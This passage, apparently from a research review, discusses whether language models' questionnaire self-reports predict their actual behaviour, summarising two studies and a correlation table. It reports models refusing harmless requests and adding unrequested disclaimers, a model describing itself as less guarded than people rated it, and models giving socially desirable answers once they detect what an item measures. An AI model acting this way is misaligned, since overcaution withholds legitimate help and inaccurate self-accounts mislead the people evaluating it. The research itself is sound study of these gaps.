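For the open-weight models, scores from written answers and ratings correlated .58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. Some of the disagreement may come from how the written answers were scored. When two judges scored the same text, they put it in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 70% to 78% of the time. Still, the judges' median score correlated .85 with human ratings on a sample of 200 answers.

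### Self-reports and behaviour

A model's behaviour is a firmer test of its ratings than a second statement of its opinions. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five traits, on which the self-reports were highly consistent.

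Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated all the replies for the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows the correlations across models. Here "guardedness" means caution and a tendency to refuse, and "responsiveness" means adapting to the user and engaging with the request.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
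|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judge models agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions predicted very little of that behavior. Guardedness is the clearest case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, although self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. With 25 models, even the .40 correlation is uncertain.

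Keeping the full distribution of answers wouldn't have solved this problem. For the seven models with available token probabilities, the probability-weighted scores correlated .999 with the averages of 30 answers. When Contreras replaced agreement ratings with another closed format, a choice between four ways of handling a scenario, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07).

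On responsiveness, the model judges' ratings followed the self-reports much more closely (.53) than people's ratings did (.18). This held after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the judges and the models they rated may share a standard for what makes a good assistant. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, and a common trait measured with noise could still explain it. It is still a reason to be careful about validating one model's output with another, and about results like Vera Pichardo's, where Claude and GPT-4o usually agreed on the rating a text deserved.

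Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar gap without using judges. They gave eight open-weight models standard questionnaires on values and personality, then calculated how likely each model was to produce prewritten replies to real users' questions. Earlier research had linked each reply to particular values or traits. A model's values ranked similarly on two versions of a values questionnaire, with an average correlation of .74, but the correlation between the questionnaire results and the reply probabilities was only about .3.

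People's questionnaire scores did predict which of these replies they found closest to their own thinking, so the weak relation between the two measures in models needs another explanation. Song and colleagues suggest that models detect what a questionnaire item measures and give a consistent, socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the answers became less consistent.

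Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers in ways that matched real groups, but produced no such shifts in the reply probabilities. A realistic difference between personas on a rating scale may therefore not extend to what the model would write. It can in some settings, since personas strongly affected the written answers about personal-care products. Those answers were about the persona's own wish to buy something, whereas Song and colleagues used other people's requests for advice and opinions.

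Free-text answers are more valid evidence than ratings for predicting how a model will treat its users, because they are samples of that treatment and independent raters can partly agree on what they contain. On a model's political opinions, free-text answers have differed from ratings but have not so far been shown to be more valid. Answers in both formats change with the wording of the question, and researchers have no independent record of the model's opinions to check them against.
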